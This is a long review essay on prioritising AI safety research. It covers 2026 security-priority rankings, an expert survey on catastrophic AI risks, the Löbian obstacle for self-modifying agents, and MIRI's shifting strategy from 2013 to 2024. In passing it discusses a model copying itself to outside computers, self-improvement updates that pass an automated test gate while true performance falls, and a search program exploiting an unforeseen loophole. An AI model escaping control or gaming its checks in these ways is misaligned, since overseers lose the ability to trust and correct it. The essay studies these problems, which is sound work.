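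The two top-ten lists barely overlap. By raw score, they share only one project, a set of protocols for auditing the security of AI companies and their systems, which ranked eighth for importance and second for cost-effectiveness. The published lists differ slightly because the team merged three related projects and filled the gaps. Those lists share two entries, information sharing and risk management for AI agents, and the auditing protocols appear only on the importance list.

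Many of the most important priorities are also among the hardest to carry out, according to Irregular's *Introducing AI Security Priorities* (2026). A national strategy to deter other countries from stealing or sabotaging AI ranked first for importance, with a score of 46.89, but scored only 0.18 for cost-effectiveness. Confidential computing, which uses special hardware to protect a model while it runs, ranked fourth for importance and scored 0.02 for cost-effectiveness. Provable safeguards against particular acts, such as a model copying itself to outside computers, ranked tenth for importance and scored 0.03 for cost-effectiveness. An online hub of security guides and tools ranked first for cost-effectiveness, with a score of 2.29, and scored 8.75 for importance.

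The two lists differ mainly because of the estimates of effort and crowding. Dividing a project's importance by its cost-effectiveness gives these two factors combined, which come to about 4 for the hub and about 2,000 for confidential computing. That is a roughly 500-fold difference, while importance varies only about fivefold among the 20 projects with published scores. This differs greatly from Kwa's view that importance varies far more than tractability. The comparison is loose, though, because Gekker and colleagues published scores only for projects at or near the top of one list or the other, and the figure for effort also includes crowding.

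The cost-effective list also favours projects that people can complete by writing something down, such as a hub, a shared vocabulary or a playbook for responding to incidents. The effort estimates cover the difficulty of carrying out a project, but a playbook protects nothing unless people follow it. Irregular, which sells security testing and audits, also has a commercial interest in the results. By raw score, auditing protocols and specifications for security testing ranked second and third for cost-effectiveness. Gekker and colleagues disclose this interest, and RAND asked independent reviewers to look for bias in the method and the recommendations.

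Still, these lists include the policy questions that O'Brien and colleagues left out, and a policy question, the deterrence strategy, ranked first for importance. Its lead is uncertain because the raters disagreed about it more than about the average project. But they did not always consider strategic work expensive. An analysis of which AI abilities would lead to which effects on society ranked eighth for cost-effectiveness.

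### The worst risks and how far they can be reduced

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries about risks instead of research areas. The study used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. Over three rounds in late 2025, the experts estimated how much harm each of 24 risks would do within five years. The study defined a catastrophe as, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or the global collapse of democracy.

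The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if companies and governments carried on as they were. The figure was 21.5% for dangerous capabilities, 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks, 18.0% for the concentration of power and 16.6% for competition between AI developers or states. These estimates are probably too high, because the experts rated only risks they knew well, and people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues. The threshold for a catastrophe, a loss of $100 billion, is also far lower than extinction.

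The experts then estimated the risks assuming that organisations make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce them. Their estimated chance of catastrophe fell to 12% for dangerous capabilities and for weapons and cyberattacks, 11% for the concentration of power and 7% for competition. No risk fell below 5%. One expert called the concentration of power "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk", because the organisations that build AI are often best placed to profit from it.

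The size of each fall is an imperfect measure of tractability. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* presents such comments as views on the tractability of the worst harms, but Saeri and colleagues did not ask how tractable any risk was. They also point out that a risk that starts at 21% has more room to fall than one that starts at 10%. Work on some risks may also have begun already.

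The scenario also assumes that companies and governments will make the effort. For competition between developers, getting them to make it is much of the problem. A fall from 16.6% to 7% suggests that the experts think restraint would work well if rivals agreed to it, but it doesn't show how likely they are to agree or what a researcher could do to help.

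## Turning a vague worry into a mathematical problem

Before experts can rate a problem, someone has to turn a worry into a question that researchers can work on. One way to do this is formalisation, which means restating an informal problem in mathematics so that people can check a proposed answer. One example in AI safety is the Löbian obstacle, which began as a worry about AI systems that build their own successors.

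### Trust as a proof

An AI system that improves itself will at some point replace itself with a better reasoner. Before it does, it should have good grounds for expecting the new version to pursue the same goal. It needs a general reason for this trust, because a system that could predict everything its successor would do would already be as capable as the successor. The natural one is that the successor reasons the same way as the original.

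Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff gave this worry a mathematical form in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* (2013). A parent agent reasons in a formal theory T, a fixed set of axioms and rules that includes ordinary arithmetic. It takes an action only after proving in T that the action is safe, meaning that it either achieves the goal or changes nothing important. The child agent uses the same theory and follows the same rule. Agents "tile" if each can approve the next.

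The notation □φ means "there is a proof of φ in T". By reading the child's code, the parent can prove that if the child takes an action a, then □(a is safe). To know that a is safe, the parent must also get from "the child has proved this" to "this is true", and it must do so for every action the child might take, without knowing which actions those will be. Full trust therefore requires T to prove □φ → φ for every statement φ.

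Löb's theorem rules that out, even though the requirement seems modest for a reliable theory. If T proves □φ → φ, then T already proves φ. The proof relies on a sentence that refers to itself.

1. Using a method of Kurt Gödel's, construct a sentence L that is equivalent in T to "if T proves L, then φ". In symbols, L ↔ (□L → φ).
2. Suppose there is a proof of L in T. Then T also proves □L → φ, because the two are equivalent. T can confirm that the proof of L exists, so it proves □L as well, and therefore φ. All of this reasoning is simple enough to carry out inside T, so T proves □L → □φ.
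3. Now assume that T proves □φ → φ. Combined with step 2, this gives a proof of □L → φ.
4. But □L → φ is equivalent to L, so T proves L.
5. Since T proves L, it proves □L, and step 3 then gives φ.

For example, let φ be "0 = 1". A theory that proved that all its own proofs are reliable would prove "if there is a proof that 0 = 1, then 0 = 1". By Löb's theorem it would then prove that 0 = 1, and therefore anything, including that every action is safe. A consistent T can prove "if the child has proved that a is safe, then a is safe" only for actions that T can already prove safe. So the parent would have to check each action itself, which defeats the purpose of building a cleverer child.

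### How trust runs out

A parent can approve a child that uses a weaker theory than its own, but then each generation must be weaker than the last. Let T₁ be T with an added axiom that whatever T proves is true, and build T₂ from T₁ in the same way, and so on. A parent using T₁ can approve a child using T, but Löb's theorem applies to T₁ too, so this parent still can't approve a child as strong as itself. A program that starts with T₁₀₀ can build one with T₉₉, which can build one with T₉₈, and after a hundred generations the line reaches T, with no extra axioms left to remove. Mathematicians can extend the sequence of theories beyond all the finite numbers by using infinite ordinals, but every descending sequence of ordinals stops after finitely many steps, so the line of programs still ends.

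The descendants also lose mathematical ability, which is odd for a line of self-improving machines. In the hydra game, a player cuts heads off a branching monster that grows new ones. Ordinary arithmetic can prove that the player beats a hydra of any particular height, but not that the player beats hydras of every height. A theory with the extra axiom that arithmetic's proofs are true can prove the general result. A parent using that theory could therefore prove something that its child never could.

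Yudkowsky and Herreshoff described two workarounds. The first lets each agent trust a successor with an equally strong theory, provided the successor's number in the sequence does not encode a proof of a contradiction in set theory. If set theory is consistent, every number passes this test, but T can't prove that they all do, and this blocks Löb's argument. However, the first agent in the sequence ends up believing that set theory is inconsistent. The second workaround, developed by the MIRI researcher Benya Fallenstein, adds an unknown number k that falls by one with each generation. An agent trusts its successor as long as k is above zero. An outside observer can see that k may be arbitrarily large, but the agent doesn't know which number k stands for. Neither workaround is a plausible design for a real AI system.

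### What the formal version gained

The formal problem attracted mathematicians from outside MIRI. Nik Weaver, who had spent a day at a MIRI workshop, responded within months. Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, replaced provability with "assertibility" and showed that a system reasoning about assertibility can in effect verify its own soundness. Weaver suggested that a self-modifying AI using this approach might have to be restricted in which parts of its own code it may rewrite.

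MIRI's workshops produced partial results on neighbouring problems. Alfred Tarski had shown in 1936 that a consistent formal language of this kind can't define its own truth, because it would then contain a version of "this sentence is false". According to MIRI's *2013 in Review*, a one-week workshop with four researchers produced the core of a way round this using probabilities. The system assigns a probability to every sentence in its language and can describe those probabilities to any accuracy short of exactness. For example, a sentence G might read "the probability of G is below one half". If G's probability were below one half, the system would be certain of that, which is what G states, so G would have probability 1. If it were above one half, the system would be certain that G was false, so G would have probability 0. G's probability must therefore be one half, and there is no contradiction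 because the system can't describe that probability exactly.

Löb's theorem also turned out to be useful for studying cooperation. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. Suppose the players are programs that can read each other's code, and each cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other will. These programs will cooperate rather than wait for each other forever. If a proof exists that both cooperate, both will find it and cooperate, and by Löb's theorem this is enough to guarantee that such a proof exists. Critch (2016) extended the result to programs with limited computing power.

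The best-known method to come out of this work is logical induction, which assigns reasonable probabilities to mathematical claims that nobody has yet proved or refuted. Standard probability theory gives a claim probability 1 as soon as it follows from the axioms, even if finding the proof would take a million years. *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (Soares, 2016) traces logical induction to two simpler methods. One kept probabilities consistent with logical relations, so that the probabilities of two incompatible claims never added up to more than 1. The other based probabilities on patterns, so that a distant digit of π was as likely to be a 5 as a 3. The simplest versions of the two methods were incompatible, and efforts to combine them led to logical induction in 2016. It treats probabilities as prices in a betting market and requires that no trader with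 a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited sum. A computer program can meet this standard, though far too slowly for practical use.

The same obstacle arises beyond MIRI's hypothetical agents. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief, which underlie models of agents in game theory, computer science and philosophy, become inconsistent when agents can reason about self-referential sentences. The paper offers two replacements that avoid the problem.

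### What it left out

The formal version does not specify which goals are good. "Safe" means safe relative to a goal already specified, so agents with a terrible goal could tile just as well as agents with a good one. The original model also puts no limit on how long an agent may search for a proof.

The biggest omission is learning. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2014) objected that AI had recently succeeded by moving from logic to statistical learning. He also argued that proofs about the physical world are no more trustworthy than statistical calculations, because they rest on assumptions about how reliable an agent's observations and memory are. A commenter on *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* thought MIRI's model separated self-modification too sharply from everything else, since a learning system modifies itself all the time.

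Work on a formal problem can also stop serving its original purpose. MIRI found that mathematicians who treated its problems as ordinary mathematics could work all day on questions close to MIRI's interests and produce nothing of value for AI safety.

Later researchers have tried to restore some of what the first version omitted. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, followed this up by studying agents that maximise expected utility instead of searching for proofs. They proved that an agent that chooses its whole plan of action at once never strictly prefers to modify itself, provided that its environment rewards only what it does, not how it thinks. The proof is short. For any plan that involves self-modification, another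 plan produces the same behaviour without it and scores equally well. Demski and colleagues find the result unsatisfying because the agent settles everything in a single calculation, which leaves no later decision for it to trust. Their first theorem about agents that decide step by step needs what they call a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" that the agent's separate choices will fit together. Twelve years after the original paper, they wrote that such theorems had a long way to go before they could give significant practical advice.

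Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, formalised the same worry in a way closer to current practice. In their setup, an AI agent proposes changes to itself, and an automated gate, such as a test suite or a reward model, accepts or rejects each one. They proved that no gate can accept every improvement and reject every other change. The proof uses a program that runs the gate on its own code, then behaves badly if the gate accepts it and well if the gate rejects it. The same argument rules out gates that make random choices and are right at least two thirds of the time.

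Guarantees become possible again if developers limit how long they test each change and how many changes they consider, because the gate can then run every candidate. But these guarantees cover only the score on the limited tests. Moser and colleagues also constructed a series of updates in which that score rises with each update while true performance falls. They acknowledge that their proofs use classical techniques and that their contribution is the formalisation. The formalisation still gives developers a concrete warning about a practice they already follow, which the original tiling paper did not.

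### Precedents and the simplification test

MIRI's hope of turning vague problems into mathematical ones had several precedents. Shannon's theory of information defines the information in an event of probability p as log₂(1/p) bits, so the result of a fair coin toss carries one bit. In 1965 Andrey Kolmogorov measured the complexity of a string of digits by the length of the shortest program that prints it. By this measure, a million zeros are simple, while a million random digits usually are not. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that anyone whose choices between gambles meet a few consistency conditions acts as if maximising the expected value of a utility function.

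These theories left things out too. Shannon's measure ignores what a message means, no program can calculate Kolmogorov's complexity for every string, and von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory takes people's preferences as given. A formalisation can still be worthwhile despite an omission if the part it captures is useful, and engineers have used Shannon's measure extensively. The precedents are weaker evidence that MIRI would succeed, since a list of famous theories leaves out the elegant ones that nobody used.

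In a 2015 post for MIRI, Nate Soares explained how it chose which problems to formalise. He said researchers should ask what they would still be unable to solve if the challenge were far simpler. For example, if they had a computer the size of Jupiter and only wanted it to make as much diamond as possible, they still wouldn't know how to write the program. The program would have to find carbon atoms and their bonds in its model of the world, and keep track of diamond even after discovering that atoms consist of smaller particles. Unlimited computing power does not help with that, so Soares concluded that some basic concept was missing.

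Chess illustrates the kind of progress Soares had in mind. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play it. Shannon explained in 1950 how a computer could in principle play perfectly, by searching all possible continuations of a game. Practical programs rely on the same idea but can't search that far, and it took another 46 years for one to beat the world champion. Soares thought that problems nobody could solve even in principle were the most likely to reveal missing ideas of this kind, and that those ideas would be useful whatever form advanced AI took.

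MIRI then applied three filters. A problem had to be open to productive mathematical work now, unlikely to be solved through ordinary work on making AI more capable, and impossible to hand over safely to a machine until people had solved it. The first two filters resemble tractability and neglectedness. The third excludes work that can wait for AI systems to do it, and it excludes more now that those systems prove new theorems. The case for a problem's importance rests mostly on the simplification test.

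The simplification test assumes that understanding should come before building. Soares defended this with an experiment in which an evolutionary search program was meant to design an oscillating circuit. Instead, it turned the circuit board into a radio that picked up a signal from a nearby computer. Tests on a simulated board would have missed this unless the researchers had thought to simulate radio waves. With superintelligence, Soares argued, such a surprise could be too dangerous to learn from. A commenter on *MIRI's Approach* asked why researchers couldn't test safety much earlier, on a population of childlike AI systems, and make the designs safer as the systems grew more intelligent. The answer depends on whether systems that behave well when they are weak will still do so when they are strong, which the test can't settle.

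### The reviews of 2016 and 2017

In 2016 Open Philanthropy examined five of MIRI's recent results. It consulted four technical advisers, including Christiano and Amodei, as well as seven computer science professors and a graduate student. It concluded that MIRI had made limited progress on agent foundations and that the agenda had little potential to reduce the risks from AI compared with other work it might fund. The advisers judged the combined output to be about what "an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student" might produce in one to three years. They agreed strongly that the research was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning, the training of large neural networks. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 instead of the $3 million over two years it had considered.

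The verdict on progress has some weaknesses. Open Philanthropy had asked for work by newer staff, so the 2013 tiling paper was not among the five results. Logical induction was included, but it was still confidential and no outside expert reviewed it. The paper closest to the Löbian obstacle built a limited form of self-trust into software for checking proofs. It did best, and its outside reviewer found it technically impressive. MIRI had also predicted that reviewers would be unimpressed without long discussions, whether or not it had made real progress. That may have been true, but it leaves a funder with little evidence for judging progress.

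The disagreement about relevance is more fundamental. One adviser thought the obstacle probably would not affect a system that judged its own reliability as people do, from evidence and experience. Another suggested adding enough axioms to cover any finite number of generations. Soares accepted that practical AI systems would almost certainly not be based on logic and that the symptoms were easy to treat one at a time. But MIRI was studying the obstacle as a symptom of a deeper gap in the theory of reasoning. If an ideal method fails when it reasons about itself, rough approximations of it will probably fail too. Soares traced the dispute to two questions: how hard it is to align a superhuman system without a principled understanding of its reasoning, and how much basic research can influence which kind of AI is developed first.

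Daniel Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, published a more detailed assessment in 2017. Dewey agreed that existing theories of ideal reasoning were unsatisfactory and that some design mistakes could be catastrophic. But Dewey could not find a case where a complete mathematical description of an ideal reasoner had helped anyone design or repair a real AI system. The agenda also had few advocates among AI researchers, including those who cared about alignment. For these reasons, Dewey gave a mature version of the agenda around a 20% chance of helping significantly if little other alignment research took place. Dewey lowered this to about 10% because training AI systems to reason in ways people demonstrate or approve looked more promising.

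The lack of advocates is the weakest of these reasons. Dewey believed that MIRI's work on decision theory was a significant advance in philosophy, even though it had also won few supporters among philosophers. On the point about real systems, Soares replied that the work of Shannon, Turing and Bayes was a better model for MIRI's research than the complete theories Dewey had in mind. Probability theory helps engineers understand many AI systems, even though nobody builds a perfect Bayesian reasoner.

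A 10% chance of helping significantly could still justify some funding for work that few others would pay for, and Dewey supported keeping MIRI's programme at about its existing size. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support* (2017) announced $3.75 million over three years and mentioned the earlier doubts. Deep learning has since produced the most capable AI systems, the scenario the advisers considered least favourable to MIRI. Yudkowsky and Soares came to feel that their alignment research had failed.

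### Could there be a simple theory of intelligence?

Richard Ngo, who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, reopened the question in 2026 with a series of posts on the history of alignment research. In *What just happened?*, Ngo argues that both MIRI and Christiano treated understanding intelligence as useful mainly for building a safe AI from scratch. Ngo hopes instead to use agent foundations to align the neural networks that companies will build anyway. On this view, the success of deep learning doesn't make the theory useless, but someone still has to connect the theory to neural networks.

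Readers of the series disagreed about whether there is a theory to find. One critic thought intelligence was probably too complicated for a theory like those in physics, so any neat account would have to rest on absurd simplifications. To this critic, studying human intelligence seemed more relevant. An early contributor to the field, whose work had supplied the main result on cooperation through Löb's theorem, doubted that agent foundations had much to do with the AI systems now under development. This contributor called it an extremely fun area of mathematics and philosophy and did not want to oversell it.

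Ngo replied that great theories look implausibly simple before someone finds them. Before Newton, few people would have expected one short equation to describe so much motion, and before Darwin, life must have looked too varied for a single explanation. Ngo added that people working in a confusing field can't easily tell whether the subject is messy or they just don't understand it yet. Another commenter pointed out that very few people had seriously tried to find such a theory of intelligence, compared with the effort that had gone into deep learning.

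This is a good reply to the claim that the mess proves no theory exists. It is a weaker reason to expect one, because Newton and Darwin are famous because they succeeded, and Ngo concedes that some fields have stayed messy. A theory would also have to arrive in time to affect how people build powerful AI.

The readers also argued about whether theory has to come first. One pointed out that steam engines existed for more than a century before thermodynamics, the science of heat and work, and that they gave scientists something to measure. Another replied that James Watt's improved engine had depended on research by his friend Joseph Black, who discovered latent heat. But Black was an experimenter, so the example supports careful study of existing AI systems at least as well as a search for abstract theory.

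## The 2013 argument for mathematics over strategy

MIRI's work on the Löbian obstacle followed from a decision about how to spend its money. MIRI is best known for technical research, but from about 2006 to 2012 it put most of its effort into public outreach and building communities concerned with humanity's survival. In early 2013, after dozens of hours of planning and advice from more than 20 outsiders, it cut back its outreach and made the mathematics of Friendly AI its main research priority, leaving a minority of the research budget for strategy.

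MIRI believed that more strategic research would be highly valuable if it was done well. Carl Shulman, a staff researcher, was to spend nearly all of 2013 on it, and Yudkowsky had already spent most of January to March on it. In the three-factor formula, MIRI accepted that strategy had a large S and based its argument for mathematics on how much progress its money would buy.

Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, defended the decision in online discussions that year and added several reasons. One persistent critic was Wei Dai, an independent researcher who had helped develop the kind of decision theory MIRI studied and who attended its September 2013 workshop. Dai knew the mathematics well but thought promoting it might do more harm than good.

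### Whether money could buy good strategy

MIRI's first premise was that good strategic research is hard to buy. Few people had the knowledge and analytic ability to contribute, and newcomers struggled to catch up because those who had done most of the analysis had never written it up clearly. Muehlhauser added that Bostrom, Yudkowsky and a few others had found most of the easy insights over the previous 15 years. Bostrom's forthcoming book *Superintelligence* had taken many person-years, and Muehlhauser was not sure it contained anything new to insiders.

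Dai replied that useful strategic writing took less effort than this. Dai found it fairly easy to write up strategic ideas as blog posts, which readers received well. Muehlhauser had the impression that insiders had already thought of most of those ideas. At MIRI's own strategy meetings, people soon turned to arguments that Yudkowsky and Shulman had known for five years or more and that, as far as Muehlhauser knew, nobody had written down.

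Dai saw this as a reason to support more writing about strategy by other people. Outsiders can't check an argument that exists only in two people's heads, so it may not be a good guide even for MIRI. And someone who wants to add to public knowledge only has to catch up with what is already public. Muehlhauser had tried many ways to get the insiders' knowledge written down. Paying them more would not have made them write faster, and paying other people to interview them mostly failed unless Muehlhauser did the writing. Muehlhauser also posted some quick, rough thoughts on one strategic question to see whether they would start a debate. This seems to have failed, though at least one reader found the post useful.

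Muehlhauser and Dai were partly estimating the cost of different things. Muehlhauser was thinking of insights that would be new to the best-informed people in the field, while Dai wanted a larger public body of argument that many people could criticise. Muehlhauser pointed out that MIRI classified writing up old insights as expository research. This was a fair point about labels, but it meant that the high cost of new insights was no objection to Dai's proposal. Muehlhauser had better evidence on the narrower question of whether money could get Yudkowsky and Shulman to write, because he had tried it.

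### MIRI's comparative advantage

The second premise was that MIRI had a comparative advantage in Friendly AI research, meaning that it would give up less than other groups by doing this work instead of something else. Yudkowsky had done more than anyone to develop the technical side of the subject, and MIRI had become a hub for it by hosting workshops. The Future of Humanity Institute was also studying strategy, and its outreach carried the prestige of Oxford University, which MIRI could not match. Muehlhauser observed that most of MIRI's publications had been about strategy, so the new plan would correct an imbalance.

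Dividing the work between institutes helps only if someone does enough of each part, and Dai thought there were obviously too few talented people working on strategy anywhere. If MIRI was right that only a handful of people understood the subject, superintelligence might arrive after only two or three people had thought hard about how to make that go well.

MIRI's premises were also in tension. It considered the unpublished strategic knowledge of a few people hard to replace, and two of them, Yudkowsky and Shulman, worked at MIRI. MIRI therefore seems to have had an unusual advantage in both mathematics and strategy. Muehlhauser thought Yudkowsky had better things to do than write up strategy, but that was a judgement about the value of the work, which comparative advantage alone can't settle.

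### Academic traction

The third premise concerned academic traction, meaning how readily established researchers will take up a problem, whatever they think of its social importance. Strategic research on AI crosses several disciplines, is necessarily speculative, and depends on assumptions that other researchers may not share, such as the orthogonality thesis (the claim that a highly intelligent system could have almost any goal). A mathematician can work on a precisely stated problem without accepting those assumptions. When MIRI posted a draft of one result, several professional mathematicians commented within hours, including the Fields medalist Timothy Gowers. MIRI gave much the same reasons for preferring mathematics to philosophy.

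Dai did not dispute that mathematics would spread more easily. But this favours mathematics only if academic interest in it does net good, and about as much as academic interest in strategy would. Dai saw no convincing argument for either claim. The objection is strong because MIRI had compared the two subjects on tractability and said little about their relative importance. Muehlhauser replied only that the point stemmed from a deeper disagreement, which he and Dai planned to discuss in person with Yudkowsky.

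MIRI soon found that the interest was limited. John Baez, a mathematical physicist, took part in the December 2013 workshop and wrote two posts about it, and MIRI's *7 new technical reports and a new paper* (2013) presented the results. But of the 35 researchers who came to the year's five workshops, only three held a university post at assistant professor level or above, and almost all were under 30. In its review of the year, MIRI wrote that people who encountered the problems had gone on to do less independent work than Muehlhauser had hoped. The leading researchers MIRI most wanted as collaborators often complained that its work wasn't formal enough, or that it took more effort to understand than they were willing to spend.

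A problem also has to keep people working on the part that matters, and MIRI's problems had not always done so. In *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014), Muehlhauser reported that newcomers found it difficult to contribute at workshops and that future workshops would be mostly or entirely for veterans. MIRI also planned to publish Yudkowsky's essays on rationality as a book, partly because the people who had contributed most had read and been influenced by them. So mathematicians could become interested in the problems without sharing MIRI's worldview, but the most useful contributors tended to know it well.

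### Mathematicians as future strategists

Another reason Muehlhauser chose mathematics was that it might produce more strategists. Technical problems attract exceptionally able young people, and some of them turn to strategy once they are involved. Focusing on technical research might therefore do more for strategy in the long run than focusing on strategy itself.

The example was Paul Christiano, who had won a silver medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad and co-written a paper on quantum money before he was 20. He first became interested in AI safety because of a puzzle about using cryptography to confine an untrusted AI. Muehlhauser thought that, after more than 200 hours of conversation with Shulman, Christiano had become one of the most useful strategists in the field.

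Dai agreed that people could move from mathematics to strategy but pointed out that they could also move to building more capable AI. Someone might enjoy a safety problem for its own sake and keep working on it after it turned out to be useful for AI in general. Or they might find that their safety problem depended on an unsolved problem in AI capabilities, and switch to that. Their papers would then attract others who cared only about the technical questions. Dai asked how MIRI would get everyone to stop if it later decided the work was dangerous. Muehlhauser acknowledged the concern but did not answer it in the discussion.

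Dai also asked why MIRI didn't recruit strategists directly, by holding workshops on strategy, posting important strategic problems, or persuading particular people to work on them. Muehlhauser said MIRI already did more for strategy than Dai credited it with, including paying Shulman's salary and publishing interviews with experts. But MIRI had no programme for strategists comparable to its mathematics workshops, so nobody could compare the two ways of recruiting.

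Christiano's story is weak evidence for the mathematical route. It is only one case, and although the puzzle attracted him, his move to strategy took hundreds of hours with someone MIRI paid to work on strategy. An institute with only mathematicians might have kept him as a mathematician. His later work on reinforcement learning from human feedback also illustrates how hard it is to keep safety research separate from progress in AI products.

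Muehlhauser also mentioned that donors, workshop participants and other people newly useful to MIRI most often named Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction when asked how they had found MIRI and come to care about its work. This complicates the argument, because at least some of the people mathematics was supposed to attract had come through the fan fiction. Mathematics may still have given the more technical readers a reason to stay.

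### What only the attempt could reveal

Muehlhauser thought that some strategic questions could be answered only by trying to build Friendly AI. These included how much harder it is to build a safe AI than an unsafe one, how many researchers can work on a safe one in parallel, how much they can safely publish, and whether engineers can add safety to any design or must build it in from the start. He gave the example of company founders, who do some analysis and then start making the product because that teaches them things they could not have worked out beforehand. He also cited the fear that tiny self-replicating machines would consume the world. People who think through the physical details realise that this is probably easier to avoid than some other dangers of nanotechnology, so they would put their effort elsewhere.

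Dai asked what strategic information the technical work had produced. Muehlhauser answered, "Very little so far," and added that MIRI hadn't been doing the work for long. Dai concluded that getting the information took a lot of resources and that the work might do a lot of harm. A few months of workshops were too short a trial to show that the method would fail, but Muehlhauser's argument relied on information that MIRI did not yet have.

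They also disagreed about whether partial progress on safety would help. Muehlhauser doubted that MIRI would build most of a Friendly AI itself, but wanted as much research as possible to be ready when someone was close to building a powerful system. He thought an AI with 120 points of safety effort behind it was surely better than one with 40. Dai thought this was unclear. An AI that is indifferent to people might fill the world with paperclips, but one whose values are almost right could be worse, because a small error might lead it to create suffering. Dai preferred research on what to do if people had to deploy an imperfect AI to prevent something more dangerous.

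Muehlhauser accepted that a near miss at Friendly AI could be worse than an AI indifferent to human values. He therefore thought it important to know how much an attempt would raise the chance of such an outcome, and he expected technical work to clarify this more than any other research. The argument is somewhat circular, because people should know about a large danger before they start, but on Muehlhauser's view they learn its size mainly by starting. Small, reversible steps would reduce this problem, and MIRI said it was working only on topics that were safe to publish. Dai worried that nobody can reliably predict which topics are safe to publish.

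### What the first year of workshops proved

By the middle of 2014, Muehlhauser was more confident in the plan. MIRI decided to finish a few strategic projects and then further reduce its strategic work, leaving most of it to the Future of Humanity Institute and others. It would spend more on mathematics and try to raise $1.7 million that year. Muehlhauser wrote that MIRI had "tested and validated" its new focus and that the technical agenda was "highly tractable", because researchers had made progress in many areas and did not feel close to running out of work.

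MIRI ran the workshops as an experiment and planned to spend only about $5,000 on each. In the second half of 2013, 227 people sent serious applications. MIRI judged 60 of them promising, and 23 of those attended a workshop that year. About half of the 23 had had little or no earlier contact with MIRI. MIRI then hired two participants, Fallenstein and Soares, according to its announcement. Soares had worked through much of MIRI's list of recommended mathematics courses before the December workshop.

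This was good evidence that workshops could produce mathematical results and potential hires. But it did not show that the agenda was tractable in the sense of the three-factor formula, because researchers can prove new theorems for years without solving much of the problem that people care about. Open Philanthropy's 2016 review found only limited progress.

Another of Muehlhauser's reasons has held up better. As outreach by universities made the subject respectable, AI researchers had begun to ask what the technical agenda was and what their students could do about it. Someone needed to have an answer, and a list of strategic questions would have given a doctoral student in computer science little to start on.

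### What became of the people and the mathematics

Nobody seems to have published a study of what the workshop participants did later, so the number who turned to strategy or to building more capable AI is unknown. MIRI's *Research Workshops* lists 33 participants for 2013, and 19 of them, including Yudkowsky, came to at least one more workshop between 2014 and 2018. Five became MIRI researchers: Fallenstein, Soares, Patrick LaVictoire, Andrew Critch and Abram Demski. Christiano was at OpenAI by 2017.

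The lists are a better record of loyalty to MIRI than of careers in AI safety. Daniel Dewey attended the Oxford workshop in November 2013 and does not appear on a later list, but he later assessed MIRI's agenda for Open Philanthropy. The lists also can't show what participants would have done without the workshops. Several of the most productive, including Christiano, were working on these problems before 2013.

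A small group continues the mathematical work. Demski now works at Resolution with Scott Garrabrant and Sam Eisenstat, who first came to a MIRI workshop in 2015. *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* traces their work to MIRI's tradition, which includes tiling agents, logical induction, several decision theories and corrigibility, the study of how to make an AI accept correction from people. These ideas have lasted long enough for researchers to build on them, but they have not yet changed how companies train their most advanced systems. Resolution's founders write that no nonprofit working on alignment theory has yet done so.

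### MIRI's turn to policy

MIRI changed direction more than once after 2014. From 2017 to 2020 it mainly pursued new alignment research that involved much more engineering. In December 2020 Soares wrote that this push had "largely failed", meaning that neither Soares nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. MIRI spent the next two years looking for better plans, talking to other researchers and writing up its views, including some of the strategic arguments that Dai had wanted to see in public.

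In its 2024 strategy update, MIRI prioritized policy and communication over research. Its main aim was an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until humanity understands such systems much better. If governments were not ready for that, the next best aim was an "off switch", the legal and technical ability to stop dangerous projects later. MIRI would continue its research, partly to support the policy work.

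MIRI gave two main reasons for the change. The first was that it had lost hope that a technical solution would arrive in time. It thought the field, including MIRI, had made little progress compared with what was needed, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of its staff more than they expected. The second was that the public and policymakers had listened. An article by Yudkowsky in *TIME* was the magazine's most visited page for a week, and the majority leader opened a US Senate forum by asking guests how likely AI was to lead to a doomsday scenario. MIRI still thought policy work was very unlikely to succeed, but every other plan it knew of seemed even less likely to.

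Not everyone at MIRI agreed. In a footnote to the update, Lisa Thiergart accepted that a push on policy could help in the short term but argued that research remained MIRI's greater comparative advantage over a longer period. Thiergart wanted more technical work that could support safety standards and persuade government scientists and decision-makers at AI companies. MIRI had also used comparative advantage to justify choosing mathematics in 2013. Eleven years later, its staff knew far more about its strengths but disagreed about what that advantage was.

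The change does not show that Dai was right in 2013, because Dai wanted more research into which strategy was best, whereas by 2024 MIRI had largely settled on one and was trying to persuade governments to adopt it. MIRI's reasons also depended on events that nobody could have known about in 2013, especially the public reaction to ChatGPT. But the case for leaving strategy and outreach to others had depended on those others continuing to do the work. The Future of Humanity Institute, to which MIRI had left much of it, closed in the same year that MIRI announced its new priorities.

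Muehlhauser's claim that technical work would teach strategic lessons also looks better after ten years than after a few months. MIRI learned something about how hard alignment was for people like its own researchers, and changed its plans as a result. It can't be sure how far the lesson extends, because its attempts may have failed partly because it chose a poor approach, and not only because the problem is hard. Dai's complaint about what it takes to learn such lessons still stands, since this one took about a decade.

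### The Alignment Project

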